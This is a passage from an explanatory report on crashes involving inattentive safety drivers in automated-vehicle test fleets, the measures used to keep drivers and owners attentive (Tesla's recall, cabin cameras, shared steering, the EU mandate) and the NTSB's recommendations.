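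Part of the debate is about what a safety driver can fairly be expected to do. In *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article for the *Arizona State Law Journal*, Houck classifies the car as Level 3 and asks whether it is reasonable to expect anybody to respond instantly when such a car endangers others. The concern is justified for a customer whom the maker has told to wait for a request to take over. Nobody could have responded usefully to the alert Vasquez received 0.2 seconds before impact.

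But the safety driver's job was to watch the road without waiting for an alert, and a driver doing so would have had seconds to respond. The NTSB also describes the prototype differently, as intended to be Level 4. Level 4 fits the SAE standard better, because Uber designed the system to do all the driving on routes it had mapped.

NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said the board remained concerned about the safety culture of the many developers besides Uber that were doing similar tests. He said this in *Highly Automated Vehicles* (2019), testimony prepared for a Senate hearing the day after the board adopted its findings.

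## Other crashes and lapses in test fleets with safety drivers

Like Vasquez, test drivers and employees at other companies have stopped watching the road in prototypes. They have texted, put on make-up and fallen asleep while the automation drove, usually without hitting anything. Crashes that clearly resulted from a safety driver's inattention are much harder to find. In those of Uber's and NHTSA's crash records that show who hit whom, another vehicle usually ran into the test car.

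A safety driver who is looking away may never respond to a hazard, but one who is watching can still take over too late or make the wrong move, so a crash does not always mean the driver was inattentive. Late takeovers are the hardest to classify, because the driver may have looked up late or may have seen the hazard and expected the car to avoid it.

### Uber's 37 earlier crashes and incidents

Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash in March 2018, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, according to the NTSB.

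| What happened | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Another vehicle hit the test car from behind | 25 |
| Another vehicle sideswiped the test car | 8 |
| The test car hit something | 2 |
| A passing pedestrian vandalised the stopped test car | 2 |

In one of the two cases where the test car struck something, it hit a bent bollard that stuck out of a bicycle lane into its path. The safety driver may not have been watching, or may have thought the car would clear it. In the other case, an oncoming vehicle entered the test car's lane, and the safety driver took over, steered away and hit a parked car. That driver was clearly watching the road and may have prevented a worse crash.

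At most one of the 37 crashes may have involved a safety driver missing a hazard ahead, yet Uber caught 18 safety drivers using phones in the last year of that period. A lapse leads to a crash only when the software also errs, so a company that judged its drivers' attention by its crash record would have found little to worry about before Tempe.

### NHTSA's count of 1,493 crashes

Espeland's analysis for NHTSA, presented in February 2026, covers far more crashes. Of the 1,493 ADS crashes between July 2021 and June 2025, 1,437 involved light vehicles. The table shows how the mix changed, with estimates from the rounded percentages in brackets.

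| Period | Light-vehicle crashes | Safety driver present, ADS on at impact | No safety driver |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July–December 2021 | 65 | 57% (37) | 5% (3) |
| 2022 | 148 | 66% (98) | 14% (21) |
| 2023 | 295 | 20% (59) | 70% (207) |
| 2024 | 495 | 10% (50) | 84% (416) |
| January–June 2025 | 434 | 6% (26) | 89% (386) |

Crashes with a safety driver and the ADS on fell only from about 37 in the first half-year to about 26 in the last, while crashes without a safety driver rose from about 3 to about 386. The drop from 57% to 6% therefore mostly reflects the growth of driverless service.

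The counts do not show which kind of operation was safer, because NHTSA did not adjust them for the miles each group drove. Companies also tend to keep safety drivers in cars with newer software or in cities they have just entered, where crashes may be more likely with or without a safety driver. Espeland states that the analysis contains no safety claims.

For three types of crash, NHTSA published a breakdown by whether a safety driver was present and what the ADS was doing.

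| Type of crash | No safety driver | Safety driver, ADS on | Safety driver had switched ADS off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test car drove into an object, animal, pedestrian or parked vehicle | 106 | 21 | 10 |
| Sideswipe, same direction: other vehicle hit test car | 234 | 29 | 16 |
| Sideswipe, same direction: test car hit other vehicle | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Backing: other vehicle hit test car | 163 | 18 | 6 |
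| Backing: test car hit other vehicle | 5 | 1 | 2 |

The table leaves out 20 crashes that NHTSA coded separately, in which a safety driver was present but the ADS was "not engaged". Rear-end crashes were the most common type, at 31% of the total, but NHTSA did not break them down in this way.

The 21 crashes in the first row, in which the ADS drove into something while a safety driver was on board, most resemble Tempe. Going by NHTSA's percentages, the cars hit debris in seven of them and a speed bump or something else under the car in four. Three involved animals, three involved parked vehicles, two involved chains or cables, one involved a pedestrian and one involved some other object. Even an attentive driver can miss debris or a thin chain. A parked vehicle or a pedestrian is usually easier to see, so those four crashes are the most likely to involve inattention, but NHTSA gave too little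 detail to tell whether they did. The row excludes crashes in which a test car ran into moving traffic.

In sideswipe and backing crashes with a safety driver present, the test car hit the other vehicle in 2 of 49 cases when the ADS was still on, and in 10 of 32 when the driver had deliberately switched it off beforehand. A driver who takes over in a hurry may steer into a vehicle that the sensors had been tracking. But drivers also take over when a situation already looks dangerous, so the figures don't establish that the ADS would have done better. The 32 takeovers do suggest that a good number of test-fleet crashes involve a driver who was attentive enough to act.

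The remaining 56 crashes involved 37 heavy vehicles, 15 shuttles and four Level 3 prototypes. NHTSA's breakdown leaves them out, so it does not show how many had a safety driver. There is no information about attention in the 37 heavy-vehicle crashes, so they cannot confirm that long motorway hauls are harder on a truck driver's attention than city testing is on a robotaxi driver's, though this could well be true. The four Level 3 crashes in four years may mean that Level 3 test drivers supervise well, or that companies drove few such prototypes on American roads.

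### Google's commuters

The best-known lapses in a prototype involved volunteers. Google's self-driving project, which became the company Waymo in 2016, lent automated Lexus cars to employees who commuted on freeways. According to Waymo's *Why we’re aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015), the volunteers drove to the freeway themselves, settled into one lane and switched the system on. The project told them the technology was at an early stage and that they had to pay attention all the time. They signed forms promising to do so and knew a camera was filming them.

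One volunteer turned round at 65 mph to search the back seat for a laptop to charge his phone. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, showed more of the footage at a motor show in Frankfurt, and Waymo (2019) published his remarks. One person was texting and another putting on make-up and curling her eyelashes. A third fell asleep at 90 km/h (56 mph), and the project ended the trial after a few weeks. The earlier account dates the trial to autumn 2012, while Krafcik placed it in early 2013.

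Neither account mentions a crash. The volunteers had rules, cameras and the threat of losing the car. That is more supervision than any owner has, yet some of them stopped watching within weeks. Google concluded that people trust technology very quickly once they see it work. This is reasonable given that someone slept at 56 mph, but the company told the story to explain why it had dropped driver assistance for cars that need no driver. Krafcik said that dozens of employees took part but not how many lapsed, and a few striking clips can't show how the rest behaved.

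The volunteers were also closer to Level 2 owners than to safety drivers. They were commuting rather than working a shift, and Google had chosen them because they were not on the project team. Their behaviour is a good reason to doubt that a promise to pay attention and a camera are enough to keep drivers attentive, but it is weaker evidence about people trained and paid to supervise.

The project also worried about distracted people having to take over. It cited a Virginia Tech study in which drivers needed five to eight seconds to regain control safely, and a NHTSA study in which some took up to 17 seconds to respond to an alert and take control. Earlier inattention can therefore cause a late takeover even if the driver is looking at the road by the time of the crash.

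### The sleeping Waymo driver

In June 2018, three months after the Tempe crash, a Waymo minivan hit the median of a freeway near the company's office in Mountain View, California. Quartz's *Waymo’s self-driving car crashed because its human driver fell asleep* summarises a report by the technology news site The Information, which cited two people familiar with the matter. They said that the safety driver, who was alone in the car, appeared to doze off after about an hour on the road. He unknowingly touched the accelerator, which switched off the self-driving software. He didn't respond to the bell signalling that the car was in manual mode, or to a second alert.

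The crash woke the driver, who turned round and drove back to the office. Nobody was hurt, and the minivan had moderate damage to a tyre and its bumper. By the time the story appeared, he no longer worked for Waymo, and the company had started putting two people in each car on night shifts.

Waymo confirmed only part of this. Leftlane News' *Waymo driver falls asleep, crashes car* (2018) quotes a company statement that the driver had "disengaged from autonomous mode and let the vehicle drift out of its lane". Only the two unnamed sources said he was asleep, but that is still the most likely explanation, since an awake driver will normally respond to two alerts or notice the car leaving its lane.

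Leftlane News argued that the automation had not failed, because the driver had overridden it by accident. The steering software had not failed, but letting a sleeping driver's foot switch it off was poor design, because nothing else was keeping the car in its lane. The accidental steering overrides that NHTSA found in 111 Autopilot crashes were similar, because those drivers also did not know they were steering.

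If he had not touched the pedal, the minivan would probably have stayed in its lane, and he might have woken up without anybody outside the company hearing about it. We can therefore infer little from this crash about how often safety drivers fall asleep, but they can evidently do so early in a shift. He had been driving for about an hour, and the industry guide published the following year suggests a break only after two hours of automated driving.

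At a company meeting about the crash, someone reportedly asked whether safety drivers were on the road for too long and was told they could take a break whenever they needed one. A safety driver interviewed by Quartz described working alone for 10 or 11 hours, sometimes until well past midnight. That driver could also take breaks on request, but said it was hard to stay focused for that long with nobody to talk to.

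### Attentive drivers who took over

In October 2018, a Waymo minivan injured a motorcyclist in Mountain View while its safety driver was paying attention. The minivan was driving itself at 21 mph in the middle of three lanes when a car on its left began to move over. According to Waymo's collision report to the state, quoted in Government Technology's *In Waymo Self Driving Car Crash Human Driver Was at Fault*, the driver took control "out of an abundance of caution" and began to change into the right-hand lane. He did not see a motorcyclist who had just moved into that lane from behind to pass him, and the minivan's rear bumper hit the motorcycle.

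The driver looked at one hazard and missed another, so the error was a wrong takeover, unlike the lapse in Tempe. Waymo's *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018) reports that the system had been tracking both the car and the motorcycle. In Waymo's own simulation, the system would have slowed and moved slightly within its lane, avoiding a collision. Waymo had an interest in that result, but it is believable because the manoeuvre was simple and the system's sensors also covered the area behind the test car.

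This crash weakens the case for having safety drivers take over at the first sign of trouble. A driver who intervenes early catches more of the software's mistakes but also interrupts it when it was about to respond correctly. Driving manually after a long period of supervising may also cause problems. *The Future Driver*, a study of California crash reports involving Level 4 cars under manual control, found that the test car was hit from behind in every rear-end crash. The researchers suggest that the safety drivers had hesitated. That is possible, but other vehicles also rear-ended Uber's test cars 25 times while the software was driving, so drivers behind may misjudge a car that moves cautiously, whether a person or software controls it.

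Successful takeovers rarely appear in crash records, but Google once had to count some in a report to California regulators. It estimated that its cars would have had 13 accidents if test drivers had not taken control, and that the cars would have been at fault in 10 of them, according to Fortune (2016). If all 13 takeovers happened during the 424,331 miles the cars drove themselves on public roads, test drivers prevented a crash about once every 33,000 miles.

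The drivers were therefore watching on at least 13 occasions when they needed to be. By contrast, Fortune (2015) described eight actual crashes from the period in which another vehicle hit a Google car, including one that had been standing at a traffic light for 17 seconds. The company's own list, in Google (2015), goes back further and includes a similar crash in October 2012, when another vehicle rear-ended a Prius stopped at a light in autonomous mode. The crash reports alone give the impression that the test drivers had little to do.

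The 13 takeovers can't be converted into a success rate, because Google did not count the serious errors that its drivers missed without consequence on roads that happened to be clear. The estimate also dates from a time when the software still made such errors fairly often, which probably helped keep the drivers alert.

### Tesla's robotaxi monitors

Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with an employee, called a safety monitor, in each car. The monitor has sat in different seats depending on the place and the type of trip.

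| Service | Where the monitor sat | Controls within reach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Austin, from June 2025 | Front passenger seat | A switch to stop the car |
| Austin, trips with highway driving, from September 2025 | Driver's seat | Steering wheel and pedals |
| San Francisco Bay Area | Driver's seat | Steering wheel and pedals |
| Austin, some cars from January 2026 | Nobody on board, though monitors at first followed in other cars | None inside the robotaxi |
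| Supervised Cybercabs, 2026 | Presumably the driver's seat | Steering wheel and pedals |

Tesla's Robotaxi safety monitors originally sat in the passenger seat with a finger on a kill switch, according to Electrek's *Tesla moves ‘Robotaxi’ safety monitor from passenger to driver’s seat*. Tesla moved them to the driver's seat in September 2025. ArenaEV quotes the company as calling the change a "self-imposed cautious first step" for trips that involved highways. Gizmodo interpreted it as a concession to regulators.

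Where the safety monitor sits affects what a crash can show about attention. A monitor in the passenger seat can stop the car but cannot easily steer it or speed up to get out of another vehicle's way. If such a monitor does nothing before a crash, the reason may be that stopping would not have helped, rather than inattention.

In May 2026 Tesla made public its full descriptions of 17 robotaxi crashes that happened between July 2025 and March 2026. *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) reproduces them. A monitor was on board in every crash. In eight, another road user hit the robotaxi, usually while it was stopped. In seven, the robotaxi hit something while driving itself, and in the other two a remote operator was driving it.

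Only those seven might point to an inattentive monitor. The cars hit kerbs twice, reversed into a wooden pole at 1 mph, drove into a chain across a car park entrance at 6 mph, clipped a parked tow truck and a trailer hitch with their mirrors, and struck a dog that had run into a junction. An alert monitor with a stop switch might have prevented some of these, since at 6 mph a car covers only about 13 feet in the 1.5 seconds a driver typically needs to react.

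But several of the hazards were hard to see from where the monitor probably sat. The pole was behind the car, and the tow truck touched the left mirror, on the far side from the passenger seat. Tesla's descriptions also omit which seat the monitor was in, whether the monitor was watching and whether anybody tried to intervene, so they are no basis for judging how attentive the monitors were.

Electrek (2026) reports that in the two crashes under remote control, the monitor had noticed that the car was stuck and asked for help. The remote operator then drove one car over a kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph and the other into a construction barricade at 9 mph. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* puts the monitors behind the wheel in both cases, but *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes* puts them in the passenger seat. The passenger seat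 is more likely for at least the fence crash, which happened in July 2025, before Tesla moved any monitors in Austin to the driver's seat. Either way, the remote operator made the immediate error. A monitor who has just handed the driving to a colleague has less reason to expect a mistake.

The clearest lapse in Tesla's service involved no reported crash. In November 2025 a passenger posted a video from San Francisco showing a Tesla safety driver asleep at the wheel of a moving car. According to Futurism's *Slumber the Influence*, the passenger wrote that the driver fell asleep three times and that the car's attention alert woke him each time. The video shows one of these episodes, and the other two are known only from the passenger's account.

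The alert probably kept the driver from sleeping for long, but he was still too tired to supervise the car, and nothing in the passenger's account suggests that the car stopped or that anyone relieved him. The Bay Area drivers are responsible for the car at all times, as with Tesla's ordinary Level 2 system (Electrek, 2025). He therefore had the same supervisory task as a Tesla owner, and he fell asleep even though he was being paid to do it and a passenger could see him.

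In a lawsuit filed in July 2026, a fired Tesla manager named Medrano accuses the company of overextending the safety operators who watched over its robotaxis (Campbell, 2026, *Fired Tesla manager says Full Self-Driving cars were 'rolling hazards'*). He says he was originally meant to oversee 15 operators in Houston but ended up with 38 (CleanTechnica, 2026, *Fired Tesla Robotaxi Supervisor Files Suit In Houston*). The cars ran around the clock in three eight-hour shifts, and his duties included auditing driving videos and riding along every week.

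These allegations come from a man who wants his job back and compensation. If they are accurate, each operator would have received well under half the attention Tesla had planned. A lapse like the one in San Francisco would then have been easier to miss, just as phone use was at Uber.

On 22 January 2026, Tesla began removing the monitors from some of its Austin cars. Hurd (2026), in *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin ‘Without Safety Monitors’ Are Accompanied by Cars*, found that cars carrying monitors were following the ones without. Motorhead, a newsletter critical of Tesla, counted 19 robotaxi crashes with monitors, 24 without them and five under remote operators up to September 2026 in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (2026). The cars without monitors had driven nearly two million miles by then, with roughly one reported crash per 80,000 miles. Motorhead gives no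 matching mileage for the cars with monitors, so the totals do not show whether on-board monitors reduced crashes.

Tesla's own summary is hardly more useful for that comparison. In July 2026 the company claimed more than 380,000 miles without monitors and "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). By Motorhead's count, cars without monitors had averaged about three reported crashes a month since May, so the claim depends on what Tesla considers notable.

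Tesla's two-seat Cybercab had been in eight reported crashes by mid-November 2026, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Four of the cars had nobody supervising from inside. The other four, in Austin, Philadelphia, Tampa and Lehi, Utah, were prototypes with a steering wheel, a brake pedal and a human supervisor. The one in Lehi hit an SUV at 11 mph. At that speed, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react can stop on a dry road within about 30 feet of noticing a hazard, but Loynds does not say how long the SUV was in view or whether the supervisor was watching.

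## Measures to keep drivers attentive and what they changed

Carmakers and test fleets have tried to keep drivers attentive with cameras, alerts, suspensions, training and second crew members. These measures can discourage drivers from looking away, or prompt them to look back at the road soon enough to react. Researchers have often studied how the measures affect where drivers look and what they do with their hands, but have rarely been able to tell whether the measures reduce crashes.

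### Tesla's December 2023 recall

In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, nearly all the Teslas on American roads, to strengthen Autopilot's checks on drivers. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), Tesla promised a wireless software update with more alerts and controls to encourage drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and watch the road. NHTSA later matched each change to the problem it was meant to solve.

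| Problem | Tesla's change | Limitation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drivers don't notice that they have overridden the automatic steering | An optional setting that also cancels cruise control, so the car slows noticeably | Off by default in cars already sold |
| Drivers use Autopilot off highways | Stricter attention checks near traffic lights and stop signs | Autopilot still works on those roads |
| Drivers stop paying attention as soon as Autopilot is on | Closer monitoring just after a driver switches it on | Tesla later changed its sensitivity and timing |
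| Drivers stop paying attention later in the trip | A one-week suspension after three or five forced shutdowns, depending on whether a cabin camera is available | Takes effect only after repeated lapses |
| Drivers overlook alerts | Larger text, higher on the central screen | Model 3 and Model Y only |

The suspension is the toughest of these changes. Under the older strike-out rule, a driver who ignored the warnings lost automatic steering only until the end of the trip. By NHTSA's description, three strikes lead to one forced shutdown, so a suspension after three or five shutdowns would take nine or fifteen strikes. The threat of suspension may deter an owner who texts every day, but it does little for one whose mind wanders. A suspension also comes too late if a driver's first long look away happens just before the car reaches a stopped truck.

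The larger alerts have limited benefit because the Model 3 and Model Y display them on the central screen, so drivers have to look away from the road to read them.

After the Williston crash, the NTSB asked Tesla to limit where drivers could use Autopilot, but Tesla left it available on roads with cross traffic. Ford blocks hands-free BlueCruise on those roads.

The wireless update reached owners quickly. Tesla had updated 90% of the recalled cars by its first quarterly report of 2024 and 98% by its third (NHTSA, 2025).

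### Crashes after the update

On 25 April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (NHTSA, 2024) cites the agency's first test results and 20 crashes of updated cars. These crashes included all three types that had led to the recall. In nine the Tesla hit something in its path, in six it lost grip, and in five the driver had accidentally overridden the steering.

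NHTSA had found 216 crashes of those types in the year to August 2023, or about 18 a month. The 20 crashes between the recall and the new inquiry work out to four or five a month. The drop is weak evidence that the recall prevented crashes, because the 20 came from a preliminary search, Tesla was still sending out the update for part of the period, and NHTSA gave no mileage.

The five override crashes point to a clearer weakness, which is that Tesla made the change designed for this problem optional. Owners had to find the setting in a menu and switch it on, and they could switch it off again, even while driving. NHTSA did not say whether any of the five drivers had used it.

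NHTSA compared the old and new software with the cabin camera unable to see the driver and found no difference in when the warnings began. This suggests that the recall changed little about the timing of warnings when the car had to rely on the steering wheel. The comparison did not measure how well the camera works.

Tesla had meanwhile released other updates outside the recall. One aimed to reduce skids on wet roads, and another addressed high-speed collisions in lanes that become turn-only. NHTSA asked why Tesla had not included them in the recall. These updates also make the recall's effect harder to assess, because any drop in crashes could have come from the car driving better rather than from drivers paying more attention.

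To separate these effects, the agency would need to compare crashes per mile before and after each change. In a May 2024 letter, it asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the recall update, as well as counts of warnings, strikes and suspensions. Those figures could show whether drivers triggered fewer warnings and whether fewer of them crashed.

### Cameras and phones in Full Self-Driving

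Full Self-Driving (Supervised) relies more on the cabin camera. In 2024 Tesla began turning off the reminders to hold the steering wheel when the camera detected that the driver was watching the road. Claims Journal reports that many owners say they can now take their hands off the wheel for long periods, although Tesla says the system requires "fully attentive" drivers with their hands on the wheel.

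Monitoring the driver's eyes addresses the NTSB's main criticism of Autopilot, that torque on the wheel is a poor measure of attention. But if the system also lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, they may take longer to steer away from a hazard and can more easily pick up a phone.

In December 2025, an X user asked Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, whether drivers could text while using version 14.2.1 of Full Self-Driving. He replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes," according to Fortune (2025). Safety experts told the magazine that texting in this way would be illegal. A month earlier, Musk had told shareholders that the company would soon be comfortable with drivers doing other things.

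A rule that depends on traffic can only take account of traffic the car has detected. If the software has missed a stopped truck, it will also treat the road ahead as clear and let the driver keep texting, even though the driver is then the only protection. The rule sounds sensible because drivers already save other activities for quiet moments, but Musk gave no evidence in his reply about how such a policy affects crashes.

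Some drivers still appear to fall asleep despite the recall and the camera. Congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi cited 43 videos that appear to show people asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026, and asked NHTSA whether it knew of the videos and had evaluated Tesla's safeguards. The videos can't show how many drivers the monitoring wakes.

### Federal investigations of Full Self-Driving

NHTSA has two large investigations into Full Self-Driving, and both concern the information the car gives its driver as well as how it drives. The first began in October 2024 and covers how the system performs in fog, glare and other poor visibility. It includes 3.2 million cars, and NHTSA had counted nine crashes, one of them fatal, when it upgraded the investigation in March 2026. One concern is that the system may not warn drivers when its view of the road is impaired.

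NHTSA opened the second investigation on 7 October 2025 to examine traffic violations such as running red lights and entering the wrong side of the road. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) puts the number of cars at about 2.9 million. By December the agency had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports from companies and four media reports, according to its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025).

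The agency wants to know whether the car signals what it will do early enough for a driver to intervene, because even a driver who is watching a red light cannot tell whether the car has detected it. At 40 mph, a car that brakes comfortably, slowing by 10 feet per second every second, starts braking about 172 feet from the line. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 164 feet to stop. The driver therefore has roughly a tenth of a second to notice that the car has not begun to slow, and one who waits longer to see whether it will brake will probably cross the line.

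Better attention monitoring would not solve the problem of drivers learning too late what the car plans to do at a traffic light. A driver could hold a foot over the brake at every light, but an earlier indication of the car's plan would make supervising it much easier.

For each crash, NHTSA also asked Tesla to assess whether an attentive driver could have intervened. The timelines it requested begin 30 seconds before the first violation and include the car's classification of the driver's attention, any alerts, and whether the driver's hands were on the wheel. These timelines would give NHTSA the information about attention that ordinary crash reports lack.

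Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, question how much the public can learn from redacted federal records. A Tesla system was reported as engaged in all three crashes they describe, but that alone does not show that the drivers had stopped watching. Public access may also be limited in Europe, where approval of Full Self-Driving rested on a safety file that Tesla asked to keep sealed, according to Popa (2026) in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*.

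### Learning to satisfy the reminder

In a month-long study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), fourteen people drove a Tesla with Autopilot, which at that point checked for hands on the wheel. On average, they received an initial warning every 3.2 miles, or about once every three minutes at 60 mph. The NTSB cites this figure as evidence of how far real use differs from the manual.

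After the first week, far fewer warnings escalated, because drivers had learned to respond to the initial alert. But they did not become more attentive overall. As the weeks passed, they spent more of the time around warnings looking away, doing other things or driving with both hands off the wheel.

Drivers therefore learned to respond to the alerts. That is still useful, since a driver who responds within seconds is less likely to spend a minute on a phone. The study had no comparison group without reminders, and drivers in such a group might have looked away even more. But carmakers should not treat a fall in escalated warnings as proof that attention has improved. The San Antonio driver, for example, responded to his last alert and then looked back at the screen.

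Drivers' beliefs about the system may limit what reminders can do. In an IIHS survey of owners of three makers' systems, between 12% and 52% of owners, depending on the system, were comfortable treating their car as self-driving. Those who were more comfortable also reported more non-driving activities. The survey cannot show which came first, because owners who like to text may persuade themselves that the car can cope. Still, drivers who have seen the car drive well for hours may give less weight to a reminder every few minutes.

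### Steering that keeps the driver involved

Some carmakers try to keep drivers involved by sharing the steering with them. With cooperative steering, the driver can press lightly on the wheel to make small corrections without switching the system off. The system may also center the car less precisely in the lane. Because drivers can feel that the steering is imperfect, they are less tempted to leave everything to the car.

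The NTSB cites research by Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura (2024) in which this kind of shared control improved driver engagement. This fits the theory of complacency, since drivers keep seeing small errors that they can safely correct. Shared control also makes the ride less comfortable, and a car that wanders in its lane could cause other problems if the driver does not correct it.

Cooperative steering also works only if the driver's hands are on the wheel. Ford allowed cooperative steering in BlueCruise, but the San Antonio driver was not touching the wheel and the Philadelphia driver seemed to be resting her forearms on it. As more carmakers sell hands-free systems, fewer drivers will benefit from cooperative steering.

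Tesla's optional recall setting takes almost the opposite approach, cancelling both the automated steering and the cruise control if the driver turns the wheel too far. This makes it clearer who is driving, but does not encourage the driver to take part while the system is on.

### Ratings in America and a mandate in Europe

The IIHS began rating Level 2 safeguards in March 2024. It rated 11 of the first 14 systems poor, two marginal and one acceptable. BlueCruise was among those rated poor, so it did well only in comparison with other makers' systems.

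IIHS testers check how accurately a car tracks the driver's eyes and head, whether it detects a phone-sized object in the driver's hand, and how hard the system is to fool. They also reward alerts that escalate quickly and systems that lock out a driver who ignores them. *Consumer Reports* has its own ratings, and the NTSB notes that they do not always agree with those from IIHS. Both organizations rate the design of the safeguards and do not measure how often cars with good ratings crash.

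A rating can push carmakers to improve only if buyers care about it, but the European Union has made driver monitoring compulsory. Since 2024, new models have needed a system that tracks the driver's gaze and warns of distraction, and since July 2026 all new cars have needed one. At speeds above 50 km/h, the system must warn drivers who look towards an area such as their lap for about 3.5 seconds. It must work in manual driving as well as partial automation, so it also covers drivers who pick up a phone before turning on the automation.

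*US may scrap the steering-wheel rule for driverless cars* (Popa, 2026) presents the European mandate and an American proposal as opposite approaches to safety. They conflict less than that suggests, because a driverless car has no driver to watch. The more important difference is that American carmakers can still sell Level 2 cars without a camera facing the driver.

It is too early to know how the mandate has affected crashes. Most cars on European roads are older than the rule, and new cars also come with other improvements, such as better emergency braking.

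### When alerts become a nuisance

The main objection to stricter monitoring is that frequent alerts can annoy or distract drivers, who may then respond by reflex or stop using a system that was keeping them in their lane.

False alerts can easily outnumber useful ones. Suppose a driver looks away 1,000 times in a month, and ten of those looks are dangerous. A camera that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 5% of the 990 harmless looks would give nine useful alerts and about 50 false ones. The camera would be right about 95% of the time, but the driver would learn that most alerts are false.

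The Tesla study supports this concern. In about half the warnings, the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel but was not applying enough force for the sensor to detect it. Such unnecessary warnings are likely to teach drivers to ignore reminders.

The objection is a stronger argument for more accurate sensors than for longer delays. Ford's five-second limit avoids many false alerts but also delays useful ones. A carmaker could instead allow brief looks at mirrors and be much stricter about looks at a phone. It could also start with a gentle alert and escalate only if the driver does not keep watching the road, which would disturb an attentive driver very little.

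### Fewer glances or fewer crashes

Monitoring could reduce the time drivers spend looking away without preventing many crashes. If drivers give up half-second glances on an empty road, they spend less time looking away, but their risk barely changes. An alert that cuts short only the rare ten-second look would hardly change the total time, but it might prevent most of the crashes in which a hazard was visible for a long time. Researchers should therefore report the average length of looks away, the length of the longest ones, and what the car was approaching at the time.

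Crashes are a better measure but are too rare for most studies. Tesla claims one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot. If a new alert cut that rate by a fifth, a researcher would need about 173 crashes before the change and 138 after it to be reasonably sure that the fall was not due to chance. That would take about 1.1 billion miles of driving in each period.

A study with a few dozen volunteers cannot cover anything close to that distance, but carmakers can, because their cars report mileage and many crashes automatically. Tesla could test an alert by giving it to a random half of its cars and comparing the two groups, which would also separate the alert's effect from that of other updates. Until a carmaker publishes a comparison like this, the case for better monitoring rests on a plausible mechanism and on crashes in which drivers had time to respond. This evidence is enough to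 justify trying better monitoring, but not to estimate how many lives it saves.

### Training and supervising safety drivers

Companies that employ safety drivers can use measures that carmakers cannot use with owners, such as rejecting applicants, setting shifts and reviewing video. But there is less evidence about how well these measures work than there is for measures aimed at owners, because the companies publish little and often change several things at once.

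Selection and training are the most common measures. Practising on a closed course, as the industry guide recommends, should reduce late or mistaken takeovers. It is less likely to prevent boredom, because a session in which an instructor injects a fault every few minutes is unlike a quiet shift. Vasquez had completed Uber's training but still streamed a television show during her shift.

If each member of a two-person crew misses one hazard in ten and their lapses are unrelated, both will miss only one in a hundred. But the same dull road may tire them both, and each may rely on the other to watch, so the true figure could be closer to one in ten. A second person also roughly doubles the cost of staffing each car.

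Uber and Waymo both went back to having two people in each test car after crashes, although Waymo did so only for night shifts. Both companies evidently thought a second person would help, but neither published a comparison of how often one-person and two-person crews missed hazards.

Shift limits should help with sleepiness, and perhaps with fading alertness. But the industry guide's suggested break every two hours may not be enough, since the Waymo driver who fell asleep had been on the road for only about an hour. Letting drivers ask for breaks is a weak substitute, because it relies on a tired person to recognise the need and speak up.

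In 2022 Waymo published a programme for managing fatigue in its test fleet, covering prevention, monitoring during the drive and action when a driver shows signs of tiredness. This is more sensible than relying on breaks alone, because a rested driver can still become sleepy on a dull route. But the published programme describes Waymo's plans and gives no figure for crashes prevented.

Live monitoring works best if somebody acts on it. If the alerts that reportedly woke Tesla's safety driver in San Francisco had also gone to a supervisor, the supervisor could have replaced him after the first one. Employees may dislike constant observation, but reviewing only the moments a camera flags would be less intrusive.

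Interviews with 26 safety drivers add a reason not to rely on discipline alone. The drivers described coping with faulty software and bearing risks created by decisions elsewhere in the industry. They may be the first to notice that a route or a new software version is dangerous, and a company that treats every lapse as misconduct could discourage them from reporting problems.

### What Uber changed after Tempe

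Uber stopped testing on public roads after the crash and resumed in Pittsburgh in December 2018. It put two people in each car and added monitoring that alerted an inattentive driver immediately. It also left Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second delay before the automated driving system could brake hard.

Uber made these changes together and announced the sale of its self-driving division two years later, so nobody can tell from its later record how much each one contributed.

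### What the NTSB asked for

After the Tempe crash, the NTSB (2019) asked NHTSA to require every company testing an ADS on public roads to submit a safety self-assessment. NHTSA would then judge whether each company's safeguards, including its monitoring of safety drivers, were adequate. Seven years later, there is still no such federal requirement.

The board asked Arizona to require companies to apply for a testing permit with a plan for preventing crashes and dealing with inattentive operators, which experts would review before the state issued the permit. It also asked the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, which represents state licensing officials, to encourage other states to do the same. Uber would have had to explain in its application how it would supervise operators working alone. The video might still have gone unwatched, so a regulator would also need to check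 later that the company was following its plan.

The NTSB has asked for better driver monitoring in consumer cars since 2017. By March 2026 it had rated five carmakers' responses acceptable and one unacceptable, although its overview page in April listed the overall response as acceptable. In 2020 it asked NHTSA and SAE International to develop a performance standard for driver monitoring, and asked NHTSA to require new Level 2 cars to meet it.

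Neither happened. NHTSA told the NTSB in July 2025 that SAE International had shown little interest, but that the agency could develop a standard by itself. It presented early research that November. The NTSB closed its requests to NHTSA as "acceptable" because research was under way, and replaced them with a more specific one. That label is generous, because carmakers still had no standard to meet.

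In March 2026 the board made six new recommendations. Two concerned crash data, and the other four dealt with how Level 2 systems work.

| Addressed to | Request |
| --- | --- |
| NHTSA | Require monitoring in new Level 2 cars that adds up short looks away, can tell the road from a phone held in front of it, and times alerts to keep looks away short |
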